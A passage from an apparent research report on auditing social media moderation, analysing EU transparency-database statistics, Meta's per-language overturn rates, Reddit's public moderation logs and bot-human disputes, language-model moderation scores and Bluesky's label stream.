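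Almost all of the decisions (99.13%) applied across the whole EU or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Only TikTok, YouTube and X varied their decisions by country enough to compare. Germany had the most statements that applied to a single country (588,000), followed by France (432,000), Italy (323,000), Poland (185,000) and Spain (169,000). That is between 3.5 and 7 statements per 1,000 inhabitants over four months, so no large country stands out much.

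Uniform application doesn't mean equal accuracy. The territory field records where a post became unavailable, but not who wrote it or in what language. If software wrongly removes a Maltese comment across 30 countries, the entry still counts as uniform. In the two-language example near the start of this report, innocent posts in one language would have been ten times as likely to be penalized even if every removal had applied across the EU.

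Country-specific decisions aren't evidence of bias either. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in some other countries, and a film can have a different rights holder in each country. Copyright may well explain most of YouTube's country-specific decisions. YouTube filed about 4 million statements that did not cover the whole EEA, and about 3.5 million statements about intellectual property that followed a third party's notice. The study doesn't report how many statements fall into both groups.

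Some of the study's figures for individual platforms can't be right. Its breakdown lists 434 million TikTok statements covering the EEA, but TikTok filed only 235 million in total. It also lists more statements specific to Spain for YouTube alone (234,000) than for all eight platforms together (169,000). The overall share of 99% comes from a separate count and looks sound.

The researchers also report that YouTube filed almost 80 statements per 1,000 users for the Netherlands, compared with about 40 for the EEA. But the Netherlands isn't among the ten most common territories, so at most about 129,000 statements applied to it alone. If the rate counted only those statements, YouTube would have no more than 1.6 million users in a country of 18 million people. The rate makes sense only if it includes statements that covered both the Netherlands and other countries.

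### Automation and speed

Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, but give no overall percentage. If each platform used automation as much as it did in the database's first 100 days, about half of the decisions were fully automated and another 40% partially automated. Nearly all the fully automated decisions would have come from TikTok, which filed 54% of the statements.

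Automatically detected content tended to receive fast decisions that applied everywhere, while manually detected content tended to receive slow decisions that applied in one country. TikTok's median delay for decisions specific to France was over 30 days, and some of YouTube's medians exceeded 100 days. The delay is counted from when the user posts the content, and many country-specific decisions follow a notice from outside the platform that may arrive months later, so these figures don't mean that French users wait longer for a decision.

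The researchers suggest that platforms may moderate more content manually, and perhaps more accurately, in languages with more moderators, such as French and Dutch. The staffing figures they collected don't support this for Dutch. In 2023, YouTube listed 24 Dutch-speaking moderators, fewer than for Greek (28) or Czech (31), and X listed only one. Yet the Netherlands stood out more than any other country on both platforms.

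### Who reports accuracy by language

The template for the standardised reports covering the second half of 2025 includes accuracy, precision and recall for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would make languages easier to compare. Trujillo and colleagues found that most platforms did not provide this breakdown.

| Platform | Breakdown | Official languages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | By language | 24 |
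| LinkedIn | By language | 22 |
| X | By language | 7 |
| Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | By country | – |
| Pinterest | None | – |

The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn, whose figures it describes as by language in one place and by country in another.

Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a substitute. This can hide the differences between languages that the breakdown is meant to reveal. Suppose 60% of a platform's posts in Belgium were in Dutch and the rest in French, and it wrongly removed 2% of the Dutch posts and 7% of the French ones. Its Belgian error rate would be 4%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that French posts were wrongly removed more than three times as often as Dutch ones.

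Even a complete breakdown would leave out people in the EU who post in Arabic, Russian or Turkish, because the template covers only official languages. X's tools may also work worst in the 17 official languages missing from its report.

Where figures by language exist, recall is more useful than accuracy for finding missed violations. As YouTube's scores showed, accuracy can stay close to 100% even when software misses most violations, so two languages with very different recall could have almost the same accuracy.

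### Meta's overturn rates

Meta published a different measure by language in its last reports before the template took effect. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and the Instagram report that Meta (2025) published for the same period, January to June 2025, give an "automation overturn rate" for each official language. This is the percentage of automatically removed content that Meta later restored. These are the rates for 11 of the 24 languages, with the number of reviewers, whom the two platforms share:

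| Language | Facebook | Instagram | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 21.3% | 111 |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% | 635 |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% | 23 |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 310 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 10.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 9.9% | 0 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 12.2% | 13 |

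On both Facebook and Instagram, the highest restoration rate for any language is about four times the lowest. That gap would be a serious inequality if the rates measured errors, but the languages rank differently on the two platforms. Meta restored 23.1% of automatically removed Italian content on Facebook and 6.6% on Instagram. Across all 24 languages, the rank correlation between the platforms is −0.31 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse), so languages with high rates on Facebook tended, if anything, to have low rates on Instagram.

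The link with staffing also reverses between the two platforms. On Instagram, languages with more reviewers had lower overturn rates (a rank correlation of −0.52), which fits the suspicion that small languages get worse moderation, but on Facebook they had higher rates (0.48). Someone who read only one of the two reports could have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other contradicts.

Meta calls the overturn rate only "directionally approximate", because some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes never get corrected. If 20% of automated removals were wrong in each of two languages, and Meta reversed half of the mistakes in one language but only 30% in the other, their overturn rates would be 10% and 6%. Users of the language with the lower rate would be worse off. This could be the case for Irish, which has no reviewers of its own. If nobody who checks the removals can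 read a post, a mistake that depends on its wording is likely to stand.

People may also post different kinds of content in different languages. On Facebook, the number of posts restored after a complaint equalled 12.8% of removals for fraud, but only 1% of removals for spam. At those rates, a language in which fraud made up 60% of removals and spam the rest would have an overall rate of 8.1%. A language with 20% fraud and 80% spam would have a rate of 3.4%, even if Meta treated each type of content identically in both languages.

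The reports don't give the number of removals in each language, so the Maltese rate could be based on very few posts. Small numbers probably don't explain the Italian or Spanish rates, because Italy and Spain have tens of millions of Facebook users.

The differences are large enough that Meta should be able to explain them. Dutch would be a good place to start because it is the only language with a rate above 20% on both platforms. An auditor could take random samples of automated removals in Dutch and, for example, Polish, have fluent speakers judge them by the same rules, and compare the results within each type of violation.

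### Do Nordic and Eastern European languages lose out?

The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati used the standardised reports to claim, in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), that Nordic and Eastern European languages are still at a disadvantage in social media moderation. The evidence is mostly about staff. No platform had moderators for all 24 official EU languages, and LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none who spoke Danish. Meta listed 2,961 speakers of Spanish and 1,923 of Portuguese, but three of Estonian, two of Latvian and one of Maltese.

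These totals exaggerate the gap, since far more people write in Spanish than in Estonian, and Meta's Spanish and Portuguese teams also moderate content from outside the EU. The results are more mixed when Meta's reviewers for the first half of 2025 are divided by the number of Facebook users in each language's main country. Croatian had 24 reviewers per million users and Slovak 21, more than French (14) or Italian (9). Polish had fewer than six, Danish about five and Latvian fewer than three.

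The claim therefore holds reasonably well for staffing in Danish and Latvian at Meta, but not for Eastern European languages in general. The overturn rates don't establish whether speakers of these languages also get worse decisions, since the rates for Estonian and Slovenian were higher than for German on Instagram but much lower on Facebook.

Staff numbers are also unreliable for comparing platforms or years. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times, and X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Meta listed 310 English reviewers in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in English. YouTube added 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

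Corrections can also change the reported number of moderators. Meta first reported six Danish-speaking moderators for the second half of 2023, then raised the number to 25 in an updated report. User numbers can be just as unreliable. YouTube employed more Danish-speaking moderators in 2025 than in 2023, but not more per million users, because its reported Danish users grew from 5.4 million to 8 million, which is more than Denmark's population of about 6 million.

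Staffing may soon matter less, or in a different way, as platforms hand more decisions to language models. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Meta's EU filing puts Instagram at 297 million users* that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its March and August 2026 reports. The totals don't show which languages lost reviewers. Spanish and Portuguese accounted for two thirds of the reviewers Meta listed in early 2025, so the cuts could have come entirely from those two languages, or they could have removed the only reviewer for a small language.

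### Groups that cannot be compared

For most groups, outsiders have even less to work with than they do for languages, because the database leaves out both the post and its author. An auditor can't use it or the transparency reports to compare:

- **Political viewpoints.** A platform could remove false claims by one party's supporters and leave up the same claims by another's, and the entries would not mention either party.
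- **Ethnic, religious and sexual minorities.** Software may mistake a slur that members of a group use among themselves for abuse, but the record would contain only the rule and the restriction.
- **Speakers of a dialect.** Even Meta's figures combine all German posts, whether the user writes standard German or Swiss dialect.
- **Types of account.** If a platform is more lenient with celebrities than with unknown users, nothing in the entry distinguishes them.

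The database's categories can't fill this gap because they describe the violation, not the person. An entry for hate speech could concern either someone who insulted a minority or a member of that minority who quoted the insult to complain about it.

A public database that listed the religion or politics of people whose posts were removed could expose them to harassment. Filling in the language field would be much safer, although counts of restrictions by language would not be enough to establish bias.

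### A claim about the law's effect on speech

Critics and supporters of the Digital Services Act disagree about whether it leads platforms to suppress lawful speech. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, an analysis by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, examined 57.4 million decisions from a single day, 31 July 2024. "Illegal or harmful speech" was by far the most common specific category, which ITIF takes as an indication of the law's potential effect on online speech. The analysis does not claim that platforms treated one group worse than another.

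That ranking leaves out nearly 90% of the decisions, which platforms had filed under the catch-all category "scope of platform service". If just a tenth of those concerned pornography, they would add about 5 million decisions, almost as many as all the specific categories combined, and speech might no longer rank first. Even a correct ranking for one day couldn't show what the law had changed, because platforms were already removing hate speech before the law existed.

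Every statement in the database must give either a legal or a contractual basis, so ITIF is wrong to write that the database has no data on whether platforms removed content for breaking their own terms or European law. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their decisions on their own terms, according to the European Commission.

That figure does not prove that the law had little effect, because a platform may have tightened its terms in response to the law, and a post can break both the law and the terms. In late 2025, Snapchat was still the only one of the eight social media platforms to mark such overlaps systematically, and it did so in 28.9% of its decisions based on its terms. For the other platforms, an outsider can't tell how many of the posts removed under their terms were also illegal.

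## Reddit's public logs and the reversal of bot decisions by human moderators

Reddit's opt-in logs list approvals as well as removals, so they can show two moderators reaching opposite decisions about the same post. The EU database can't show this because it holds only restrictions. If a bot in a subreddit (a Reddit community) removes a comment and a volunteer later restores it, the log contains both actions. Since both decisions are about the same comment, an auditor can test outcome consistency without finding two posts similar enough to compare.

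### How a community opens its log

By default, only moderators can read their community's log. A community can publish its log by inviting a bot called publicmodlogs, which copies the entries to a public feed. Hundreds of communities have done this.

Each log entry records the moderator, the action, the post or comment, the time and sometimes a reason. The three entries below are invented, but they follow an example in *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of five years of these logs. AutoModerator is Reddit's built-in bot, which applies rules that each community's moderators write, such as lists of forbidden words.

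| Time | Moderator | Action on the comment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | AutoModerator | Remove | Matched a word filter |
| 14:40 | Volunteer A | Approve | – |
| 17:15 | Volunteer B | Remove | Incivility |

An outsider can see from these entries that two volunteers disagreed and that the comment stayed down. The log doesn't include any conversation between them, because moderators discuss cases in private channels.

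Reddit announced in 2018 that it was aligning its moderation with the Santa Clara Principles, which call on companies to publish figures, notify users and let them appeal. *Through the Looking Glass* (Juneja, Rama Subramanian and Mitra, 2020), an early audit of public logs, examined whether the volunteers who run subreddits follow these principles too. The later data are not encouraging, since only about 594,000 (16%) of the 3.7 million comments that Alipour and colleagues studied had an interpretable reason in the log. Moderators may have explained some of the other decisions to users elsewhere.

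### Disputed cases in 24 communities

Alipour and colleagues collected logs from 24 subreddits and kept only the 4,272,178 approvals and removals. They classified 783 of the moderators as human and 67 as bots. The humans took 55.9% of these actions and the bots 44.1%.

The researchers treated each comment, together with all the actions on it, as one case. Disputed cases, in which moderators took contrary actions, contain 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. That is about one in seven actions, not one in seven cases as their abstract says. Each disputed case involves at least two actions, so moderators disputed at most about 289,000 comments, or roughly one in 13.

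The researchers then sorted the disputed cases by who acted first and who acted last:

| First moderator | Last moderator | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.00% |
| Human | Human | 7.79% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Human | Bot | 0.73% |

In 93% of the sequences that run from bot to human, the bot removed the comment and a human approved it in the next action.

### Two figures that seem to conflict

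A few lines earlier, the same paper gives figures that suggest a much smaller role for bots. It puts 53.86% of the disputed material (311,465 actions) in cases that involved only humans, and 46.14% (266,786 actions) in cases with at least one bot. The researchers therefore write in the abstract that almost half of disputed cases involved automated decisions. But according to the table above, at least 92% of disputed sequences began or ended with a bot.

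One figure counts actions and the other counts sequences, but that difference alone doesn't reconcile them. If the cases with bots contain 266,786 actions, there can be at most about 133,000 such cases. They make up at least 92% of the sequences, so there can be at most 11,300 cases with only humans. Those cases would need to average more than 27 approvals and removals each to reach 311,465 actions, which is hard to believe.

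The 53.86% is more likely the share of disputed actions that humans took, whether or not a bot was also involved. When a bot removes a comment and a human restores it, each takes half of the actions. If every sequence in the table had exactly two actions, humans would have taken 51.7% of them. A few longer sequences, in which a second volunteer stepped in, could easily raise this to 53.86%.

If that explanation is right, bots took part in more than nine in ten disputed cases, rather than almost half. Disputes between humans alone would cover at most 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of the total. The researchers have published their code but, for ethical reasons, not their data, so only they could confirm the explanation.

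### Filter errors and planned reviews

One community's filter for racist language included "europoor", a mocking word for Europeans. AutoModerator removed a comment in which a user called themselves a "fellow europoor" and joked about keeping their body fat up until spring. A human moderator reversed the removal, so the case is classified in the data as a bot-to-human dispute. The removal was clearly a mistake, because the user was making fun of themselves and the rule was meant to stop racism.

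Another filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for the letters "tren", so it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched".

Alipour and colleagues call this pattern overmoderation by bots. They point out that when a bot acted first in a disputed case, 95% of its actions were removals, compared with 31% for humans. But a bot set up only to remove content would score 100% on this measure, however accurate it was. The share of bot removals that humans later reversed would be more informative. The paper doesn't give it, but its other figures imply that at most 235,000 comments went straight from a bot's removal to a human's approval. That is at most one in eight of the bots' 1.88 million actions, though the share of removals alone would be higher if the bots also approved many comments.

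Some of these reversals were routine approvals rather than corrections. Moderators can use a bot to hold comments until a human has looked at them. One bot message in the data reads "we are spam filtering all comments by default". In a community that works this way, every acceptable comment produces a bot removal followed by a human approval, and the study counts the comment as disputed even though nobody disagreed.

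Moderators also sometimes remove a whole discussion and restore it later. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put their entire thread under review. If one volunteer removed a thread of 500 comments and another restored it, that single decision and its reversal could add 500 disputed cases to the log.

Other disputes seem to reflect differences in judgment. Among comments with a stated reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading (users arriving from another community to disrupt a discussion) were also more common among disputed cases. Formatting violations were mostly undisputed, since anyone can check whether a title is too long. Whether a remark is trolling depends on what its author intended, so two careful moderators can disagree without either making a mistake.

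In 11,587 pairs of contrary actions by human moderators, the one who reversed the other's decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. The researchers conclude that experts correct their less experienced colleagues, but the data don't show which moderator was right. Seniority also brings authority, and 51 days is a small difference among volunteers who may serve for years.

### Why an undisputed decision can still be wrong

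Most of the undisputed decisions probably never received a second review that the log could have recorded. The log contains 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so at most about 570,000 comments received more than one action. The other 85% or so received exactly one. Another moderator may have reviewed some of these and agreed, but a moderator who agrees with a removal doesn't have to create a log entry.

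The number of disputes therefore depends on how often moderators check each other's work:

share of decisions disputed = share checked × share of checked decisions that the second moderator reverses

Suppose that in each of two communities, moderators would reverse 20% of their colleagues' decisions if they reviewed them all. Moderators in the first community review 5% of decisions, and those in the second review 50%. The logs will show reversals of 1% of decisions in the first community and 10% in the second. The second will therefore look ten times less consistent, although its moderators agree with each other just as often and correct far more mistakes.

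*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a survey of 110 moderators, found that they vary widely in how they use the queue where Reddit collects items for review. Moderators are also more likely to revisit a removal if the affected user complained, so disputed cases overrepresent persistent users, as successful appeals do on the large platforms.

Some political subreddits among the 24 communities used AutoModerator to remove comments with words such as "idiot". One of these filters removed a comment by a user who described scrolling through comments "like an idiot". This was the same kind of mistake as the one with "europoor", but Alipour and colleagues found that human moderators rarely reversed such removals. An auditor who treated undisputed decisions as correct would conclude that the filters were most accurate in the communities where moderators left the errors uncorrected.

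An auditor could estimate how often bots are wrong by having several people judge a sample of single-action cases under the community's rules, without telling them what the bot decided.

### How well the text predicts the decision

Alipour and colleagues also measured how difficult the cases were, using a quantity called pointwise V-information (PVI). It compares two predictions of a decision, one by a model that has read the comment and one that ignores it:

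PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

The researchers used a sample with equal numbers of approvals and removals, so the second prediction is always about 50%, and its base-2 logarithm is −1. If the model reads a comment and gives the actual decision a probability of 90%, the PVI is log₂ 0.9 + 1, or about 0.85. If the text doesn't help, the PVI is 0. A negative value means the text lowered the probability the model gave to the actual decision. Moderators removed one mild comment about "a good experiment" after a dispute, and its PVI was −2.887, which means the model had given removal a probability of about 7%.

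The V stands for the family of models used to make the prediction, here RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model from 2019. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the sample, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every case from a version of the model that was not trained on that case.

They then gave six newer language models the same comments, along with the community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove each comment. They treated the last action in the log as the right answer. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.

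| Type of case | PVI compared with undisputed human cases | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | – | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, with a bot | Higher (easier) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Disputed, humans only | Lower (harder) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | Lower (harder) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

On a balanced set, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5 and always answering "approve" gives 0.33. Llama 70B therefore did no better than chance on disputes between humans, and GPT-5 Mini's 0.42 suggests that it chose one answer far more often than the other. The score of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions is only modestly better than chance.

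Disputes involving a bot were easier to predict, perhaps because many began with a crude keyword match. A model that processes the whole sentence can identify "entrenched" as unrelated to a banned topic.

The low scores for undisputed bot decisions are more surprising. Bots sometimes remove comments because the account is new or has a poor reputation on Reddit, which a model can't tell from the text. Some of the bots' decisions may also have been mistakes that nobody corrected, in which case a language model that judged those comments correctly would be marked wrong.

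### Are disputed cases inherently hard?

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder to judge and that improving language models is an unpromising way to deal with them. The evidence for this is weak. PVI measures how much information one model can extract from the text, and a stronger model might extract more. The models were also not given the rest of the conversation, which moderators often need to recognize trolling.

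Treating the last action as the right answer creates another problem. Suppose two volunteers disagree about a whole class of comments, and whoever logs in later decides the outcome. Half of these comments would be approved and half removed, and no model could predict which from the text. A better model would not improve the score, because the score would measure how arbitrary the outcomes are rather than how well the model judges comments. That arbitrariness is the relevant finding for an audit of consistency.

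The models are also old. The newest one with a known date is GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, and both it and Gemini Flash were cheaper versions of larger models. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of what language models can do at the end of 2026. The next section covers research comparing language models with Bluesky's moderation decisions.

A separate analysis looked at what made Llama 70B agree with individual human moderators in disputed cases. It agreed with about 53% of removals for comments of average clarity, as measured by PVI, and with about 65% for comments two standard deviations clearer. The baseline agreement rate also varied between communities, typically from 46% to 60%. Some communities may have clearer rules, or their moderators may apply the rules more evenly, but the analysis can't show which.

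### Communities, bots and dates

The 24 subreddits are far from typical. They include r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics, where users argue a lot and may distrust moderators. Volunteer moderators who agreed to publish their logs know that outsiders are watching, and may decide more carefully than other moderators.

The selection also favoured communities with many disputes. The researchers needed at least 250 disputed cases ending in approval and 250 ending in removal from each subreddit, which ruled out even busy communities if their moderators rarely reversed a decision. The 13.54% figure is therefore probably too high for communities with public logs in general, let alone for Reddit as a whole.

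The researchers identified bots by looking for "auto", "bot" or "modlogs" in the username, which would misclassify a volunteer named RobotFan or a bot named Janitor. Missing a bot would distort the results more than mislabeling a human, because the average bot took about 28,000 actions and the average human about 3,000. If a human corrected a missed bot's error, the correction would also look like a disagreement between two humans, so human disputes may be even rarer than they seem. Zhou, Young and colleagues used almost the same method in *Who, Why, and How* (2026), on Reddit data up to December 2025, and acknowledge that it may misclassify some accounts.

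The data end on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the researchers wanted to exclude any effect of language models on moderation. The bots in the study are therefore older, mostly keyword-based tools.

The study also treats the five years as a single period, although the logs would allow a test for drift. An auditor could calculate the share of one filter's removals that humans reversed each month. A rising share might mean that users had found new, harmless uses for a forbidden word, or that the community had recruited more volunteers to check the filter's work.

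Many of the disputed comments criticize moderators or Reddit itself, so some volunteers may be removing complaints about their own decisions. The study can't confirm this because it sorted only the disputed comments by topic. An auditor could test for this bias by comparing how often moderators removed criticism of themselves with how often they removed equally rude comments about something else.

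### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Moderators may consistently apply a standard that isn't in the written rules. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to recover such standards from past removals in 97 subreddits. Their data came from an earlier project, not from publicmodlogs. That project recorded new comments between May 2016 and March 2017, checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, and kept the text.

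For each community, they trained a model on equal numbers of removed and ordinary comments. During training, they split every comment into two parts, had the model score each part separately, and combined the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. This taught the model to score short phrases on their own. The researchers could then give every community's model the same list of phrases and compare the results:

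| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

"Trump" strongly predicted removal in a community about video games, where politics is off topic, but not in one about politics. "Russian" scored high in r/politics because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. Moderators presumably objected to the accusation rather than the word, so the score reflects both how people used the word and what moderators would tolerate.

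The scores are also not removal rates, because half of the training comments had been removed. Taken at face value, a score of 0.96 means the odds of removal are 24 to 1 in a balanced sample. If moderators removed 5% of all comments, the odds for a comment with "Russian" would be 24 × 5/95, or a probability of about 56%. If they removed 1%, the probability would be about 20%.

The written rules were of limited help in predicting removals. ChatGPT achieved an average F1 score of 0.70 when given only a community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A model trained on each community's past removals reached 0.81. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model reached 0.82. The moderators' past decisions followed predictable patterns that the rules didn't state.

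These scores are higher than those in Alipour and colleagues' study partly because the task was easier. Kim and colleagues compared removed comments with ordinary ones, most of which were harmless. The approved comments in a moderation log are ones a moderator acted on, often after a bot or user had flagged them, so they look more like the removed ones.

A table like this can reveal differences between communities, which are free to set different standards, but it can't show whether moderators within one community agree. If one volunteer removed every comment with a certain swear word and another removed none, the word could get the same score as if both had removed half. Public logs include the moderator's name, so an auditor could combine the two methods and calculate scores for each volunteer in a community.

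### From keyword filters to language models

Reddit is now replacing the kind of bot that Alipour and colleagues studied. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Rules Hub will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but Reddit has promised not to change existing setups until it has tested the replacements with moderators. In September, Reddit extended Rules Hub to communities that had never configured AutoModerator, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

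A system that understands jokes should make fewer mistakes like the one with "europoor". Public logs could help test this if a community with an open log switched to such a system. The auditor would compare the share of automated removals that humans reversed before and after the switch. But if volunteers trusted the new system more and checked half as many of its removals, the reversal rate would fall by half even if the system made just as many mistakes.

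Moderators themselves could run a better test by putting the same old posts through Rules Hub every few months and checking whether its decisions change. According to Android Authority, they can already try out a rule on older posts before switching it on, and inspect logs of why the system acted.

Outsiders may soon have less access. According to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026), Reddit said it would end its RSS feeds, which let other programs follow its pages automatically, on 13 November 2026. It stopped accepting requests for public access to its programming interface at the end of October, and plans to close the remaining access in March 2027. Bots that depend on that interface will have to move to Reddit's own developer platform. If publicmodlogs doesn't move, its feed could stop just as communities begin to replace their keyword filters,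 so an auditor who wants to compare the filters with their replacements should save the existing entries now.

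## Bluesky's public stream of moderation labels

On Bluesky, which had 41 million users at the end of 2025, an outsider can collect the moderation decisions, the posts they concern and a random sample of unlabeled posts. The outsider can then estimate how much rule-breaking content the moderators missed. Reddit's public logs alone don't allow this estimate because they list only items that a moderator acted on.

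### How a label reaches a post

Bluesky runs on AT Protocol, an open standard for exchanging posts between servers. Moderation works in five steps:

1. A user writes a post, and a personal data server stores it. Bluesky runs the default servers, but users can run their own.
2. A relay gathers new posts from all the servers into one public feed, called the firehose.
3. A labeler, which is a moderation service, reads the firehose and reports from users. It publishes its labels in a second public feed, the label stream.
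4. An index combines the posts with their labels.
5. The app hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it normally, depending on the label and the user's settings.

Bluesky separates moderation from storage partly because users could otherwise escape a server's decision by moving their data to another one.

Anyone can run a labeler, but every user gets the company's own Bluesky Moderation Service by default. It was the only labeler until March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were 62 labelers by 1 May 2024, and that community labelers issued 89% of all labels that April. Most community labels had little to do with harmful content. The busiest community labeler tagged images that lacked a text description for blind users. The studies below therefore concentrate on the company's own service.

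A label's main fields, according to AT Protocol's *Labels*, are the labeler, the address of the post or account, a short value such as "rude", and the time. With the address alone, an auditor can find the server that stores the post and download its text and images, which is impossible with an entry in the EU database. Unlabelled posts come from the firehose, which in 2024 kept them for only three days, so an auditor has to record the firehose continuously or collect posts from users' servers later.

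The public label doesn't include a reason or a classifier score, or show whether software made the decision. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes a history for each report that marks activities as automated or manual, but that history is in moderators' internal software.

### Missing posts and withdrawn labels

Singh and colleagues collected 18.3 million labels from 2025, of which 15.7 million applied to posts and 2.4 million to accounts. They retrieved the posts for 10.68 million labels. The other third of the post labels pointed to deleted posts, missing accounts or unavailable servers.

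These losses varied by label. In its 2025 transparency report, Bluesky (2026) counted about 762,000 spam labels, of which roughly 114,000 applied to accounts. The other 650,000 or so applied to posts, but the researchers could retrieve only 78,000 of those posts. For "sexual-figurative", a label for erotic drawings and similar art, they found posts for nearly nine in ten labels. The spam-labeled posts they retrieved were largely political activism and humanitarian appeals, probably because the obvious spammers' accounts were gone. Anyone who judged Bluesky's spam labels by these posts could easily conclude that Bluesky was suppressing activists.

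Withdrawn labels can also distort the results. A labeler withdraws a label by publishing a second one that cancels it. According to AT Protocol, the original then disappears from the stream, while the cancellation stays. Someone who downloads a year of labels afterwards would miss many decisions that Bluesky has reversed, so its moderation would look more accurate than it was.

This may have happened with "needs-review", a temporary label for suspicious accounts. Bluesky reported applying it 370,000 times, but Singh and colleagues counted only 214,000. The effect on posts is probably small overall, because the Singh data contain about 207,000 cancellations, equal to 1.3% of post labels. An auditor who records the stream live can keep both the original label and its cancellation.

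The two records otherwise agree well. Bluesky reported 16.49 million labels, not counting takedowns. The researchers' total without takedowns is about 16 million, and withdrawn labels could partly explain the 2% to 4% gap. Bluesky's reporting is therefore more consistent than that of most of the large platforms in the EU database.

### Does a slow label mean a human decision?

Labels don't show whether a person or an automated system made the decision, so Singh and colleagues inferred this from the delay between post and label. They assumed that labels applied within seconds were automated and that delays of hours or days indicated human decisions. This assumption can be tested against Bluesky's transparency report, which gives the share of each label that the company applied manually.

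| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Applied manually, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 1.1–2.9 seconds | 1% |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8–9.8 seconds | 1% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6–33.9 seconds | 18% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7–19 seconds | 8% |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3–9.7 hours | – |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4–15.7 days | 100% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6–20.5 days | 100% |
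| Sexual-figurative | 10.8 days | 1.3–43.1 days | 0% |
| Intolerant | 13 days | 4–47 days | 100% |

The paper's introduction gives the median delay for porn labels as 7.1 seconds, but either figure is far too short for human review. A short delay is therefore strong evidence of automation. Software applied most nudity labels within seconds, but 5% took more than 32 days, which fits Bluesky's report that people applied 18% of nudity labels.

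A long delay is much weaker evidence of a human decision. Half of the takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, a narrow range for moderators working through separate cases. The researchers collected 210,516 posts for this label but had only 31,129 after removing duplicates, and most had no language tag. Bluesky may have removed a huge spam campaign in a single batch several hours after it began. A person might have made one decision that software applied to tens of thousands of posts, or software might have done everything.

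Late reports can also make software look slow. When someone reports a user-made list of accounts, Bluesky's software checks the list's name and description and hides it if they are toxic. If the first report arrives after three weeks, the delay is three weeks, even though no moderator made the decision. The same could happen with posts if Bluesky used software to judge reported ones.

For labels that people apply, the delay includes the wait for a report and the time the report spends in the queue. Bluesky had large review backlogs in early 2025, so a shorter delay later that year wouldn't necessarily mean that software had replaced human reviewers.

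Bluesky was slow to apply the sexual-figurative label, yet it recorded none of these labels as manual. Singh and colleagues found an explanation in the company's previous report, which said Bluesky mostly applied this label after users appealed against a wrong label on their art. People review every appeal, so the delay was probably a better guide to human involvement than Bluesky's own figure.

A post's timestamp can be wrong because the user's software supplies it. Balduf and colleagues found posts dated 1185 and 1776. Singh and colleagues removed posts dated before June 2024 and those with negative delays, but a post imported with a month-old date would still appear to have gone a month without a label.

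Despite these problems, labeling delays may reveal a change in automation that the EU's automation field could miss. In spring 2024, Balduf and colleagues found that Bluesky's own spam labels were slow enough to suggest manual work. By 2025, the median delay was under two seconds. Software had probably taken over much of this work, although the later figure covers only the small share of spam that survived.

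### How often the labels were right

To measure precision, Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine harm labels. Two of the researchers marked each post as safe or unsafe, and a third decided when they disagreed. They judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe, a precision of 0.837.

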